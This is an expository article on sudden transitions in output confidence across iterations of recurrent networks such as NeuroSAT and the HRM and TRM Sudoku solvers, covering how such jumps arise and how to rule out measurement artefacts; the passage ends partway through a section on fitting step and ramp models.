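# Sudden transitions in output confidence across iterations in recurrent neural networks, and what they indicate

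## Recurrent networks that can be read after every iteration

A recurrent neural network updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, by repeatedly applying one learned computation. Some of these networks can give an answer after every iteration. On hard puzzles, the answer often stays wrong or uncertain for many iterations and then, within one or a few more, becomes correct with an output probability close to 100%. Such a jump is a confidence transition. The first documented case is NeuroSAT, a network for logic formulas that Selsam, Lamm and colleagues presented in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). Most of the newer evidence comes from small Sudoku solvers that appeared in 2025 and 2026.

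### One update, repeated

Write x for the puzzle and s(t) for the hidden state after t iterations. One iteration computes

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x),

and F has the same weights every time. A second function, the readout, turns the state into an answer, y(t) = g(s(t)). Because g needs only the current state, it works after iteration 3 as well as after iteration 300, and applying it does not disturb the run.

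The more familiar recurrent network reads a sequence, taking in a new word or slice of sound at each step, so the length of the input fixes the amount of computing. The networks in this section receive the whole puzzle at the start, and further iterations give them more computing time on the same problem. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) draws this contrast explicitly. Many designs feed x in again at every iteration, as the formula shows. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) explains that without this injection the network could lose the original problem along the way.

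The iteration budget is the number of iterations used in training or in standard evaluation, but the formula can be applied more times than that. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes networks that are trained with a fixed number of iterations and run for more at test time on harder problems. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) trained a Sudoku solver with 32 iterations. On puzzles with only 17 given digits, it solved 94.1% after 32 iterations and 96.6% after 64, with the same weights.

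### Logits and confidence

The readout produces raw scores called logits. A yes/no question needs only one logit z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into the probability of "yes". A logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. A choice among several options needs one logit per option. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. A Sudoku solver has nine logits for each of 81 cells, so it produces 81 separate distributions, and getting a single number for the grid requires choosing how to combine them.

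Confidence is the probability that the readout assigns to its current answer. If the probability of "yes" is 27%, the answer is "no" and the confidence is 73%. The definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, though confidence and correctness may well go together in practice. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reports that confidence was a good proxy for correctness on all three of its problem types, good enough to take the final answer from the iteration with the highest confidence. That finding is about particular networks and tasks, so it needs to be checked again for each new one.

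### Where a run can end up

A one-number example covers most of the vocabulary for runs. Leave out x, since it never changes, and let the update be

F(s) = 3s / (1 + 2s²).

From a start of 0.1, the next states are 0.29, 0.75, 1.06 and 0.98, approaching 1. At exactly 1, the update gives 3/3 = 1, so the state stays there. A state that the update leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and a fixed point that draws in nearby states is an attractor. By symmetry, −1 is also an attractor. Zero is a fixed point too, but it repels nearby states because the update roughly triples s near zero. Every positive start converges to 1 and every negative start to −1. These two sets of starts are the basins of the two attractors, and zero is the border between them, so the nearly identical starts 0.00001 and −0.00001 converge to opposite attractors.

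A saddle point needs a second direction, so we add a number r that halves at each iteration. The point (0, 0) now attracts along r and repels along s. A run that starts at r = 1 with a tiny s first moves towards the saddle, stays near it while s is still too small to notice, and then moves away along s.

Suppose the example has a readout with logit 8s − 1 and the correct answer is "yes". The run that ends at 1 has a logit of 7 and gives "yes" at 99.9%. The run that ends at −1 has a logit of −9 and gives "no" at 99.99%, and further iteration will not change it. The point −1 is then a spurious fixed point, where the state has settled but the readout gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

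Some trained networks have attracting fixed points with wrong answers. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives 51 computer-assisted certificates, from small networks for 4×4 Sudoku, about such points and their removal by changing how the input conditions the update. The search specifically targeted near-fixed points with wrong answers, so the certificates establish that spurious attractors exist but not how common they are.

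A network can also have the right answer while its state is still changing. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures correctness and settling separately. The first-solve time is the first iteration at which the decoded grid is exactly correct. The relative update is the size of the change in the state from one iteration to the next, divided by the size of the state.

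### SAT and Sudoku

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula consists of clauses, each clause is a list of variables or negated variables (literals), and every clause needs at least one true literal. Take three variables and four clauses:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or c
- a or not c

Whatever b is, the first two clauses together require a to be true. The third then requires c to be true, and the fourth holds because a is true. So the formula is satisfiable, and b can be either true or false. Adding one negation to the last clause, so that it reads "not a or not c", makes the formula unsatisfiable. Since a must be true, the new clause requires c to be false, but the third clause requires c to be true.

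A formula with three variables has only eight possible assignments. One with 40, the largest size in NeuroSAT's training, has about a trillion, though good conventional solvers avoid trying them one by one. When reading confidence curves, it matters that a "yes" has a short proof, the satisfying assignment, which anyone can check clause by clause, while a "no" in general has no proof that short.

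Sudoku is a constraint problem of the same kind. Each of the 81 cells must take a digit from 1 to 9 that differs from the digits in the 20 other cells of its row, column and 3×3 box. Some cells are already filled in, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Most of the recent studies use Sudoku-Extreme, a collection introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A puzzle's difficulty rating is the number of times a fast conventional solver has to guess and backtrack, and the collection's average is 22. A network gets credit for a puzzle only if all 81 digits are right.

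NeuroSAT outputs only the probability that a formula is satisfiable, so the assignment has to be decoded from the hidden state. A Sudoku solver outputs the solution itself, so one can track confidence and correctness together after each iteration.

### Message passing, HRM and TRM

In a message-passing network, the hidden state is divided among the nodes of a graph. Palm and colleagues represent every Sudoku cell as a node with its own vector and connect it to the 20 cells it must differ from. In each iteration, every node sends a learned message to each neighbour, adds up the messages it receives, and computes its new vector from the sum, its old vector and the original content of the cell. NeuroSAT's graph has one node per literal and one per clause, and the network receives the formula only through the graph's structure. An iteration first updates the clauses from the literals they contain,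 then the literals from their clauses and their negations. At the end, a small network maps each literal's vector to one number, its "vote", and the average of all votes is the logit.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), introduced by Wang and colleagues in June 2025, uses two Transformer modules, the kind of network that language models use, instead of a graph. It has 27 million parameters in all. A fast module updates its state z_L from its own previous state, the state z_H of the slow module, and the puzzle. After several fast updates, the slow module updates z_H once. The readout applies a softmax to z_H alone. One full pass is called a "segment" and counts as one iteration here. The standard budget is 16 segments. Wang and colleagues motivated the two speeds by analogy with the brain, but the two speeds seem to matter little for performance. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical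 Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module, enlarged the fast one to eight layers and got about the same performance. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, accordingly treat a whole segment as a single update F, which is usually enough for studying output curves.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), published in October 2025, simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM has one two-layer network and carries two quantities forward: y, the current proposed answer in vector form, and z, the working memory. These are easier to interpret than HRM's carried quantities. The network updates z six times from the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once from y and z. Three such rounds make one iteration. On Sudoku-Extreme, the best version has 5 million parameters and solves 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. That version mixes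 information between cells with a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP); a version that uses the Transformer's attention mechanism reaches 74.7%. Both HRM and TRM have a small extra output that estimates whether to halt.

In HRM's usual configuration, one iteration consists of six passes through four-layer networks, or 24 layers in all. In TRM, it consists of 21 passes through two layers, or 42 in all. A plot with one point per iteration therefore cannot show whether a change that appears to take one iteration was sudden or gradual across those layers.

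### What training asks of the early outputs

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives low probability to the right answer. It matters which iterations the loss is computed at.

Selsam and colleagues computed the loss once, after the 26th and last iteration. The readout g was therefore trained only on final states, and its output at iteration 5, for example, need not be meaningful. The network can keep its intermediate results in a form that g does not decode. It can also make different amounts of progress per iteration. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped Transformers to follow a path of eight steps through a graph, with a loss on the final answer only. In one model, which used the same weights in every iteration, some runs advanced mainly one node per iteration and others mainly two.

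The alternative is to compute a loss after every iteration, which is called deep supervision. Palm and colleagues used it because the target digits are the same at every step, which encourages the network to reach the solution and stay there. HRM and TRM use a variant in which the training procedure computes the loss and updates the weights after each segment, then passes the state to the next segment, but blocks gradients from later losses from reaching earlier segments. This trains each segment only to bring its own output close to the full solution, not to produce a state that helps later segments. Ren and Liu describe the resulting goal as solving an extremely hard Sudoku in one step, which may help explain why networks trained this way solve puzzles abruptly.

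*Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) compares the two regimes directly. It fine-tunes copies of Huginn, a language model that repeats a block of layers, on Python code with different losses. It then tests each copy at several fixed numbers of iterations on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Iterations | Loss on final iteration only | Loss averaged over iterations |
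|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 32 | 26.8% | 27.4% |

The final success rates are nearly equal, but the early ones differ a good deal. With final-only loss, the success rate starts at zero and climbs more steeply. These rates are measured over many problems, so they don't show whether a single run jumps. Still, they suggest that the shape of an output curve depends partly on the loss. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image generator, where deep supervision made stopping early much less harmful to the output.

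A flat stretch is therefore weaker evidence in NeuroSAT than in HRM or TRM. In NeuroSAT, the early readout may be uninformative. In the Sudoku solvers, training pushes the readout to give the best available answer at every iteration of the budget, and the loss heavily penalizes high confidence in wrong digits. If the output is still wrong at iteration 10, the network probably doesn't contain the solution in a form the readout can use, though it could contain it in another form.

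### A flat run that turns confident

The one-number example from above, with its readout 8s − 1, already produces the curve in question. Start it at s = 0.00001:

| Iteration | State s | Logit | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.00027 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.0073 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.066 | −0.48 | 38% |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.35 | 97% |
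| 11 | 1.02 | 7.20 | 99.9% |

A recurrent network's output may barely change for six iterations, then switch from an unsure "no" to a confident "yes" between the eighth and the tenth. NeuroSAT's runs on satisfiable formulas look much like this, and Ren and Liu found that the error in single HRM runs stays flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly.

The state roughly triples at every iteration from the first to the ninth, by the same rule, even though the last column barely changes until iteration 8. Nothing special happens at that iteration, and the example involves no search or moment of decision. The length of the plateau depends only on how close to zero the run began, and a start ten times closer adds about two iterations.

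A trained network with thousands of state variables might behave like this, or it might be trying out and discarding candidate solutions during the plateau. The curve alone does not show which. To interpret the jump, one first has to check whether it is real or an artifact of the readout or plotting, then what the hidden state does at the same iteration, and only then whether the jump shows a decision, a learned algorithm or neither.

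## The first documented case: a network that solves logic formulas

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT as a classifier, labeling each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and never providing an assignment. Yet when the trained network confidently predicts "satisfiable", one can almost always read a satisfying assignment from its hidden state. The work appeared in 2018 and then at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. In his dissertation, *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*, Selsam (2019) credits his two advisers with helping to design the experiments that explained these results, which "had remained puzzling anomalies for several months".

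### The graph and the two updates

Renaming a formula's variables, reordering its clauses, or swapping one variable with its negation throughout doesn't change whether the formula is satisfiable. NeuroSAT's design builds in these symmetries. Its graph has edges connecting each literal to the clauses that contain it, and a second kind connecting each literal to its negation. The nodes have no names or order, and all nodes of the same kind share the same weights, so the trained network accepts formulas of any size.

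For n variables and m clauses, the literal vectors form a table L with 2n rows, and the clause vectors form a table C with m rows. Each row has 128 numbers. The formula enters as M, a table of zeros and ones with a 1 wherever a literal occurs in a clause. One iteration consists of two updates:

C, C′ ← C_u( C′, Mᵀ · L_msg(L) )

L, L′ ← L_u( L′, Flip(L), M · C_msg(C) )

L_msg and C_msg are small multilayer networks that turn a node's vector into a message. Multiplying by Mᵀ adds up the messages each clause receives from its literals, and multiplying by M adds up the messages each literal receives from its clauses. Flip swaps each literal's row with the row of its negation, so the update for "a" also uses the current vector of "not a". C_u and L_u are LSTMs, standard recurrent units with gates that control how much old content they keep, and C′ and L′ are extra vectors that the LSTMs carry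 from one iteration to the next. The second update uses the clause vectors that the first just produced.

In the first update, the clause "a or not b" from the small formula in the previous section receives the sum of the messages from "a" and "not b". In the second update, "a" receives the messages from every clause that contains it, such as "a or not b" and "a or b", along with the vector of "not a".

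In the earlier notation, the state s consists of all four tables, x is M, and F is the pair of updates. The readout applies a third small network, L_vote, to each row of L. This gives 2n votes, and their mean is the logit. Positive votes count towards "satisfiable".

All literals start with the same learned vector, and all clauses start with a second one. After one iteration, a literal's vector can therefore reflect only how many clauses it occurs in and how long they are. Information about the rest of the formula arrives over later iterations, so on a hard formula the network cannot give a well-founded answer immediately.

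### Pairs of formulas that differ in one literal

On many collections of formulas, a classifier can do well just by counting, for example because formulas with more clauses are more often unsatisfiable. Selsam and colleagues wanted training data that would make such shortcuts useless. Their generator, SR(n), works as follows:

1. Draw a random clause length, a little over 4 on average, and pick that many of the n variables.
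2. Negate each of them with probability one half and add the resulting clause to the formula.
3. Ask a conventional solver whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it is, go back to the first step.
4. Once a clause has made the formula unsatisfiable, keep that formula, and make a copy with one literal of the last clause negated.

The copy is always satisfiable. Some assignment satisfies all the earlier clauses, and it must violate the last one because the original formula is unsatisfiable. Violating a clause means making every literal in it false, so negating any one of them makes the clause true under the same assignment. The two versions of the small formula in the previous section, which end in "a or not c" and "not a or not c", form such a pair.

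An SR(40) formula has 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, and the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal occurrence out of roughly a thousand. Exactly half of the formulas are satisfiable. They are easy for conventional solvers but not trivial, because MiniSat, the solver used in the generator, has to backtrack over several steps at once almost ten times per formula on average. An LSTM that read the encoded clauses in sequence could not get above 50% accuracy even on its training set.

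NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. After 26 iterations, the number used in training, it correctly classified 85% of SR(40) test formulas. It was correct on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones, so about seven out of eight errors were satisfiable formulas classified as unsatisfiable.

### The votes during a run

Selsam and colleagues plotted every vote at every iteration. Their main example is a satisfiable formula with 20 variables, and therefore 40 votes, run for 24 iterations. For several iterations, nearly all the votes are weakly negative. A few scattered votes turn positive during the next few iterations, but the mean hardly moves. Suddenly all the votes become strongly positive. They then converge, and the network's state stops changing.

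Made-up numbers show why a few positive votes have so little effect. If all 40 votes are −1, the logit is −1 and the probability of "satisfiable" is 27%. If four of them rise to +3, the mean is −0.6 and the probability is 35%, still a weak "no". In this run, the individual votes jumped together. The mean alone could not show this, because it can hide a staggered process in which literals switch one after another. Training did not require the votes to jump together, because the loss depends only on their mean, and a few very large votes would have lowered the loss just as well.

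On unsatisfiable formulas, the output never jumps and stays at a weak "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs. Satisfiable formulas that the network gets wrong produce the same flat curve, so a flat curve after 26 iterations could mean either that the formula has no solution or that the network hasn't found one yet. More iterations sometimes reveal a solution. Selsam's dissertation includes a run that reaches its solution after 150 iterations, and NeuroSAT can also solve formulas larger than any it was trained on if it runs for longer.

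The evidence for the shape of the curve is mostly visual. Selsam and colleagues write that the network "seems" to behave in a qualitatively similar way on every satisfiable formula it classifies correctly. They do not report how many iterations the rise usually takes, or how often it is gradual. Their claim that the network almost never answers "satisfiable" wrongly is better supported, because the network classified 96% of the unsatisfiable test formulas correctly.

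### Reading the assignment out of the hidden state

In the 20-variable example, after the votes converge, one of the two literals for most variables has a clearly higher vote than the other. The higher votes are all about equal, and so are the lower ones, so the votes give one bit per variable. In this run, those bits form a satisfying assignment. In general, though, the votes don't reliably reveal the assignment, because L_vote reduces 128 numbers to one and preserves the assignment only by chance.

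The full literal vectors work better. Selsam and colleagues projected the vectors for a satisfiable SR(40) formula onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They coloured each literal by its value in the assignment that the run eventually finds. From iteration 12 until the jump, the two colours are mixed and no straight line separates them. At the jump, the literals form two clusters, one for true and one for false.

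This suggests a decoding method. A standard clustering procedure, k-means, finds two centres, Δ₁ and Δ₂, among the literal vectors. For each variable x, one then compares

‖x − Δ₁‖² + ‖not x − Δ₂‖² with ‖x − Δ₂‖² + ‖not x − Δ₁‖²,

where x and "not x" stand for the vectors of the two literals. If the first sum is smaller, x goes with the first cluster and its negation with the second. Otherwise it is the other way round. Nothing marks either cluster as "true", so there are two candidate assignments, and one checks both against the clauses.

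The method finds a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable SR(40) formulas, and the network classifies 73% of them as satisfiable. If the network classified all the decoded formulas as satisfiable, about 96% of its correct "satisfiable" answers come with an assignment that anyone can verify. This is much better evidence than the plots, because two arbitrary guesses among a trillion possible assignments would almost never include a satisfying one.

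The finding that the clusters separate only at the jump is less certain, because it comes from a two-dimensional projection of a 128-dimensional state, and a projection can hide a separation. The colours also refer to the final solution, so before the jump the vectors might already encode a different, nearly correct assignment.

Later work gives some reason to think so. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, reimplemented the design with some changes, such as random starting vectors, and trained it on only 50,000 formulas. With the single-bit target, their version classified 83.9% of SR(40) formulas correctly, and clustering solved 59.2% of the satisfiable ones. On satisfiable formulas, the clustered assignment violated an average of 1.27 clauses, compared with about 22 for a random assignment. Since the solved formulas contribute zero, the unsolved ones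 must average about three violated clauses out of some 228. On unsatisfiable formulas, the average was 2.62, where the best possible value is 1. So in this version, the hidden state holds a nearly satisfying assignment even when the network has not found a solution.

Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, ran NeuroSAT for 500 iterations on much larger formulas, with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. They read an assignment from the sign of each literal's first principal component. After the first iteration, the assignment exactly matched the majority vote, which sets a variable to true if it occurs more often unnegated than negated. This match follows almost directly from the network's design, because when all clauses have the same length, a literal's vector after one iteration can depend only on how often the literal occurs.

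Over about the next 30 iterations, tens of variables changed value per iteration and the assignment moved closer to a satisfying one. After that, fewer than two variables changed per iteration on average. If small formulas behave in the same way, the last step to a solution may change only a variable or two, and the output may jump because the formula has gone from almost satisfied to satisfied. This is a guess, because Shoham and colleagues studied the hidden state rather than the votes, and their formulas were very different from SR(40). Still, their result and the near-solutions in the reimplementation both suggest that NeuroSAT provides useful information before it has a satisfying assignment, which Selsam and colleagues had found unclear.

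### Why the plateau is a weak "no"

Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one. In their discussion, they also make the broader claim that the work has "definitively established" that neural networks can learn discrete search without a hard-coded search procedure. The narrower conclusion implies a prediction about the two levels of confidence, which one can calculate from the reported rates, although their paper does not include the calculation.

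Take 1,000 SR(40) formulas, half of them satisfiable, and treat an answer of "satisfiable" as a signal that the network has found a solution. The 73% and 96% accuracies then give these counts:

| | Signals a solution | Signals none |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | 365 | 135 |
| Unsatisfiable formulas | 20 | 480 |
| Total | 385 | 615 |
| Share satisfiable | 95% | 22% |

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. When it has found no solution, a calibrated classifier should give P(satisfiable) = 0.135/0.615, or about 0.22 (a logit of about −1.3). When it signals a solution, it should give 0.365/0.385, or about 0.95 (a logit of about 2.9).

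NeuroSAT's loss pushes the output towards these values. The loss for a satisfiable formula is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to "satisfiable", and for an unsatisfiable one it is −ln(1 − p). Suppose the network cannot tell the formulas in some group apart, and a fraction q of them is satisfiable. Its average loss on the group is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. For the 615 formulas without a signal, the average loss is 0.53 at p = 0.22 and 1.02 at p = 0.01. A confident "unsatisfiable" would be nearly right for most of them but very costly for the 135 that do have a solution.

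A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, so finding one justifies high confidence. Failing to find one within 26 iterations is only moderate evidence that none exists. If the network searches for assignments and sometimes finds one, training should therefore teach it to answer "no" with low confidence until it finds one, then "yes" with high confidence.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The training set included smaller formulas, which are easier, so the best plateau value over all of training is probably somewhat below 0.22. The 0.95 is an average that includes the 20 false signals, and a network that had checked its assignment could be more confident. Selsam and colleagues show the votes as shades of colour and describe the plateau only as low-confidence, so checking the −1.3 would require running the network again and recording the logits.

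The calculation also doesn't determine how quickly the output climbs between the two levels it predicts, so a slow climb would fit it equally well. The climb can be sudden only if the feature that the readout responds to appears suddenly, or if the readout responds to it very steeply.

The loss applies only at iteration 26, so the two levels are also calibrated for that iteration. Solved runs stop changing, so a state that reaches its solution at iteration 12 should look much the same at 26. For unsolved runs, the output at iteration 12 depends on how closely the state then resembles an unsolved state at 26. If the network had a loss at every iteration, the calibrated answer for unsolved runs would change over time. Early on, when it had solved, say, 10% of the satisfiable formulas and given no false signals, 450 of the remaining 950 would be satisfiable, and the calibrated answer for them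 would be 47%. By iteration 26 it would be 22%, so the plateau would drift downwards even in a run that had made no progress.

### Other training targets

If the confidence curve reflects what counts as proof for the question a network was trained on, a network trained on a different question should produce a different curve. Selsam and colleagues describe two such cases with the same architecture.

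The first is a network they call NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula in its training data contains a small unsat core, which is a set of clauses that no assignment can satisfy together. They used three cores, of three to nine clauses each. Two encode the pigeonhole principle, for example that three pigeons cannot go into two holes with at most one in each. To make a pair of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, they negated one literal in a core, which made it satisfiable, and added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable. They then negated a literal in the last clause to get the satisfiable formula, and put the original core back into that formula to get the unsatisfiable one.

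NeuroUNSAT classified its whole test set correctly. In the published example, it becomes highly confident that a formula containing the nine-clause pigeonhole core is unsatisfiable, whereas NeuroSAT never reaches such confidence in that answer. The hidden state also shows that the answer is based on the core, because in 98% of test cases the core's few literals formed their own cluster. In this dataset, a core proves a formula unsatisfiable as conclusively as a satisfying assignment proves one satisfiable in SR(40), so the loss favours high confidence in "unsatisfiable".

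Selsam and colleagues found no evidence that NeuroUNSAT learned a general procedure for proving unsatisfiability. As far as they know, it only memorized the three patterns. This is a reason for caution when reading other networks' curves, since a network can become highly confident, and be right, because it recognizes a familiar pattern.

In the second case, they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. This version was highly accurate. It gave reasonable predictions within a few iterations and showed no discernible transition. Unlike NeuroSAT, which rarely gives a false "satisfiable", it made errors in both directions.

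A likely reason is that partial evidence is more useful for this question. If a literal occurs in many clauses and its negation in few, that shifts the odds even before the formula is solved, so the network can improve its predictions gradually. For the formula as a whole, an assignment that violates only one clause doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. In SR(n), even the unsatisfiable formulas have such assignments, because removing the last clause makes them satisfiable.

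The comparison is limited because the per-literal version changed both the question and the amount of supervision, with one target for every literal instead of a single bit. The paper also describes the experiment in only a few sentences, without accuracy figures or plots, so "no discernible transition" is again a judgement by eye. Still, the experiment shows that message passing on this graph does not by itself produce a jump.

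Most later work with the architecture has moved away from single-bit supervision. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) trained a simplified version to predict the unsat cores of real problems, in order to guide conventional solvers. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) still includes NeuroSAT but trains it either on satisfying assignments from a solver or with a loss that needs no labels. A recent network called NeuroSAT may therefore never have had the training that produced the 2018 curves.

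## Recording the output at every iteration and ruling out artefacts

Selsam and colleagues judged the shape of NeuroSAT's runs by eye, but a confidence curve can look abrupt only because of how someone computed or plotted it. To check for this, one saves the logits, the decoded answer and the hidden state after every iteration, and continues each run past its iteration budget. One then keeps the runs separate, locates the jump in each, and tests whether a gradual change would explain the run as well as a sudden one.

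### Making the record

Storing logits is better than storing probabilities. Krishna and colleagues ran TRM in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, any probability above 0.998 rounds to 1, so changes above that value are lost. Logits lose less, although bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a slow drift can look like a series of small jumps.

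The hidden state takes up more room, with 99,328 numbers per puzzle in the attention version of TRM. At 32 bits each, that is about 0.4 megabytes per iteration and 200 megabytes for a run of 512 iterations. With a thousand puzzles, it may be more practical to save full states for a subset and only summary figures, such as the size of each update, for the rest.

Runs should continue past the iteration budget because a curve that is still flat there may change later. When Krishna and colleagues extended TRM from 16 to 512 iterations, it solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles it had not solved by iteration 16. In evaluation mode, however, TRM's code halts at the last permitted iteration and resets the hidden state at the next call. Calling the network again after iteration 16 therefore starts a new run instead of continuing the old one, and the joined record shows confidence collapsing at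 the budget and then climbing again. Raising the iteration cap before the run begins avoids this.

The record should also include software settings. One attention-based TRM solved 531 of 1,000 puzzles by iteration 16 in one evaluation and 521 in another, probably because the software used a different routine to compute attention. The jump in a particular run may therefore occur at a different iteration or disappear on other hardware.

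Each run has its own row in the data, and the puzzle is the unit of statistical analysis. The 512 iterations of one puzzle are repeated measurements of a single run, so Krishna and colleagues resample whole puzzles when they estimate uncertainty.

### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Confidence in the current answer | Squeezes changes near 0 and 1, so steady progress can look like a jump |
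| Logit | The raw score, without the squeezing | Has no natural scale, and under softmax an equal rise in all options changes nothing |
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread over the options | Is equally low for a confident right answer and a confident wrong one |
| Loss | How much probability the right answer gets | Requires the solution, and a few confident errors can dominate it |
| Exact match | Whether the whole answer is right | Is always 0 or 1 in a single run, so it can only jump |
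| Hidden-state update | How far the state moves in one iteration | Can be large while the answer stays the same |

For a choice among several options, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest is more useful than either logit alone.

Measured confidence also depends on the function that converts logits into probabilities. The TRM models in Krishna and colleagues' study were trained with StableMax, a replacement for softmax that grows much more slowly. It turns a logit z into z + 1 if z is positive or zero and into 1/(1 − z) if it is negative, then divides by the sum as softmax does. If one digit has a logit of 5 and the other eight have 0, StableMax gives that digit a probability of 6/14, or 43%, while softmax gives it 95%. Applying softmax to the logits of such a network would therefore overstate its confidence and make the rise in confidence look sharper.

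Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the options. For nine digits it ranges from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to 2.2, when all nine are equally likely. In a yes/no run where the probability of one answer rises from 27% to 99.9%, entropy first rises from 0.58 to 0.69 and then falls to 0.01. Any yes/no run that crosses 50% has this peak, so the peak alone is not evidence of a burst of confusion before the answer.

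The average loss can be the same in two very different situations. If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.001 in one of 50 blank cells and is certain and correct in the others, the average loss is 0.14. It is also 0.14 if the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.87 in all 50 cells.

Exact match is reliable for Sudoku, where each puzzle has one solution, but less so for mazes. On 1,000 mazes, 212 of TRM's final answers differed from the stored path, yet 191 of those were valid routes from start to goal. Counting correct cells isn't a good substitute, because most of a maze is background. The 21 invalid answers had 97.5% of their cells right on average, slightly more than the valid alternative routes.

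It also matters whether a solve count is cumulative. TRM matched the stored path at some iteration in 806 mazes, but at the last iteration in only 788. A cumulative curve can never fall, so it does not show the 18 mazes where the match was later lost.

By iteration 16, the median relative update to the hidden state on the correctly matched mazes was around a millionth. The ordinary record could not show this because it was in bfloat16, where a number cannot change by less than roughly 0.4%. Krishna and colleagues reran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the updates, and kept the solve times from the original run so that the rerun could not change which mazes counted as solved.

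### Steady drift, exact match and averages

Suppose a run's logit rises by exactly 1 at every iteration. The probability then behaves like this:

| Logit | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If the logit rises steadily by about one unit per iteration, confidence climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 in four iterations and barely changes before or after. Going from 10% to 90% always requires the logit to rise by 4.4 units, which takes many iterations if the drift is slow and only one if the logit rises by 4.4 units per iteration. Plotting the logit itself shows that this run has no sudden change, because the plot is a straight line.

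The one-number example from the first section passes that check. Its logit rises by 1.0, 2.8 and 3.9 in iterations 9, 10 and 11, so the acceleration is real. But its state had tripled at every iteration from the start up to iteration 9. An accelerating logit rules out the sigmoid as the cause of the jump, but the jump could still come from exponential growth that began long before. Plotting the logarithm of the logit's distance from its plateau level can reveal such growth, which appears as a straight line.

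Exact match sharpens a curve in another way. Let each of 50 blank cells be right independently with the same probability:

| Each cell right | Whole grid right |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

If errors were independent, a gain of five percentage points in per-cell accuracy would take the grid from almost always wrong to almost always right. The effect is slightly stronger for the hard puzzles in Krishna and colleagues' set, which have 55 to 60 blanks. But wrong digits in a Sudoku tend to occur together. If all the errors did, the grid would be right exactly as often as a single cell, and its accuracy would rise no more sharply. Real networks are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

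In a single run, exact match stays at 0 until the last wrong cell is corrected and then switches to 1, even if the number of wrong cells falls from five to zero one at a time. The first-solve time is therefore a useful marker, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden. The number of wrong cells at each iteration is evidence of whether it was, as is the number of violated clauses for SAT.

Multiplying 50 cell probabilities into one probability for the grid causes the same problem. An average over the cells avoids it, as long as it excludes the digits the puzzle provides. With 31 given cells at 100% and 50 blanks at 60%, the average over all 81 is 75%. The lowest cell probability is also worth recording, because it shows when the last cell settles.

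Averaging over runs hides jumps. If 16 runs each jump from 0 to 1, one at each iteration from 1 to 16, their average after iteration t is t/16, the same straight line that 16 steadily rising runs would produce. This is how the loss that Ren and Liu measured in HRM can fall smoothly on average while dropping suddenly on single puzzles. The median can instead exaggerate jumps. In this example it is 0 up to iteration 7 and 1 from iteration 9, so it jumps in the middle of the budget, where only two of the 16 runs do.

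### Fitting a step and a ramp

One can locate a jump by noting when the logit passes 10%, 50% and 90% of the way from its typical value on the plateau to its typical value at the end. The 50% point gives the jump's position, and the number of iterations between the 10% and 90% points gives its width. A steady climb over 20 iterations has a width of 16.

A change-point test then compares how well two curves fit the run. The step model has three free values: the level before the change, the level after it, and the iteration at which the change happens. A reasonable ramp model stays flat, climbs in a straight line and stays flat again. It has four free values, because the climb starts at one iteration and ends at another.

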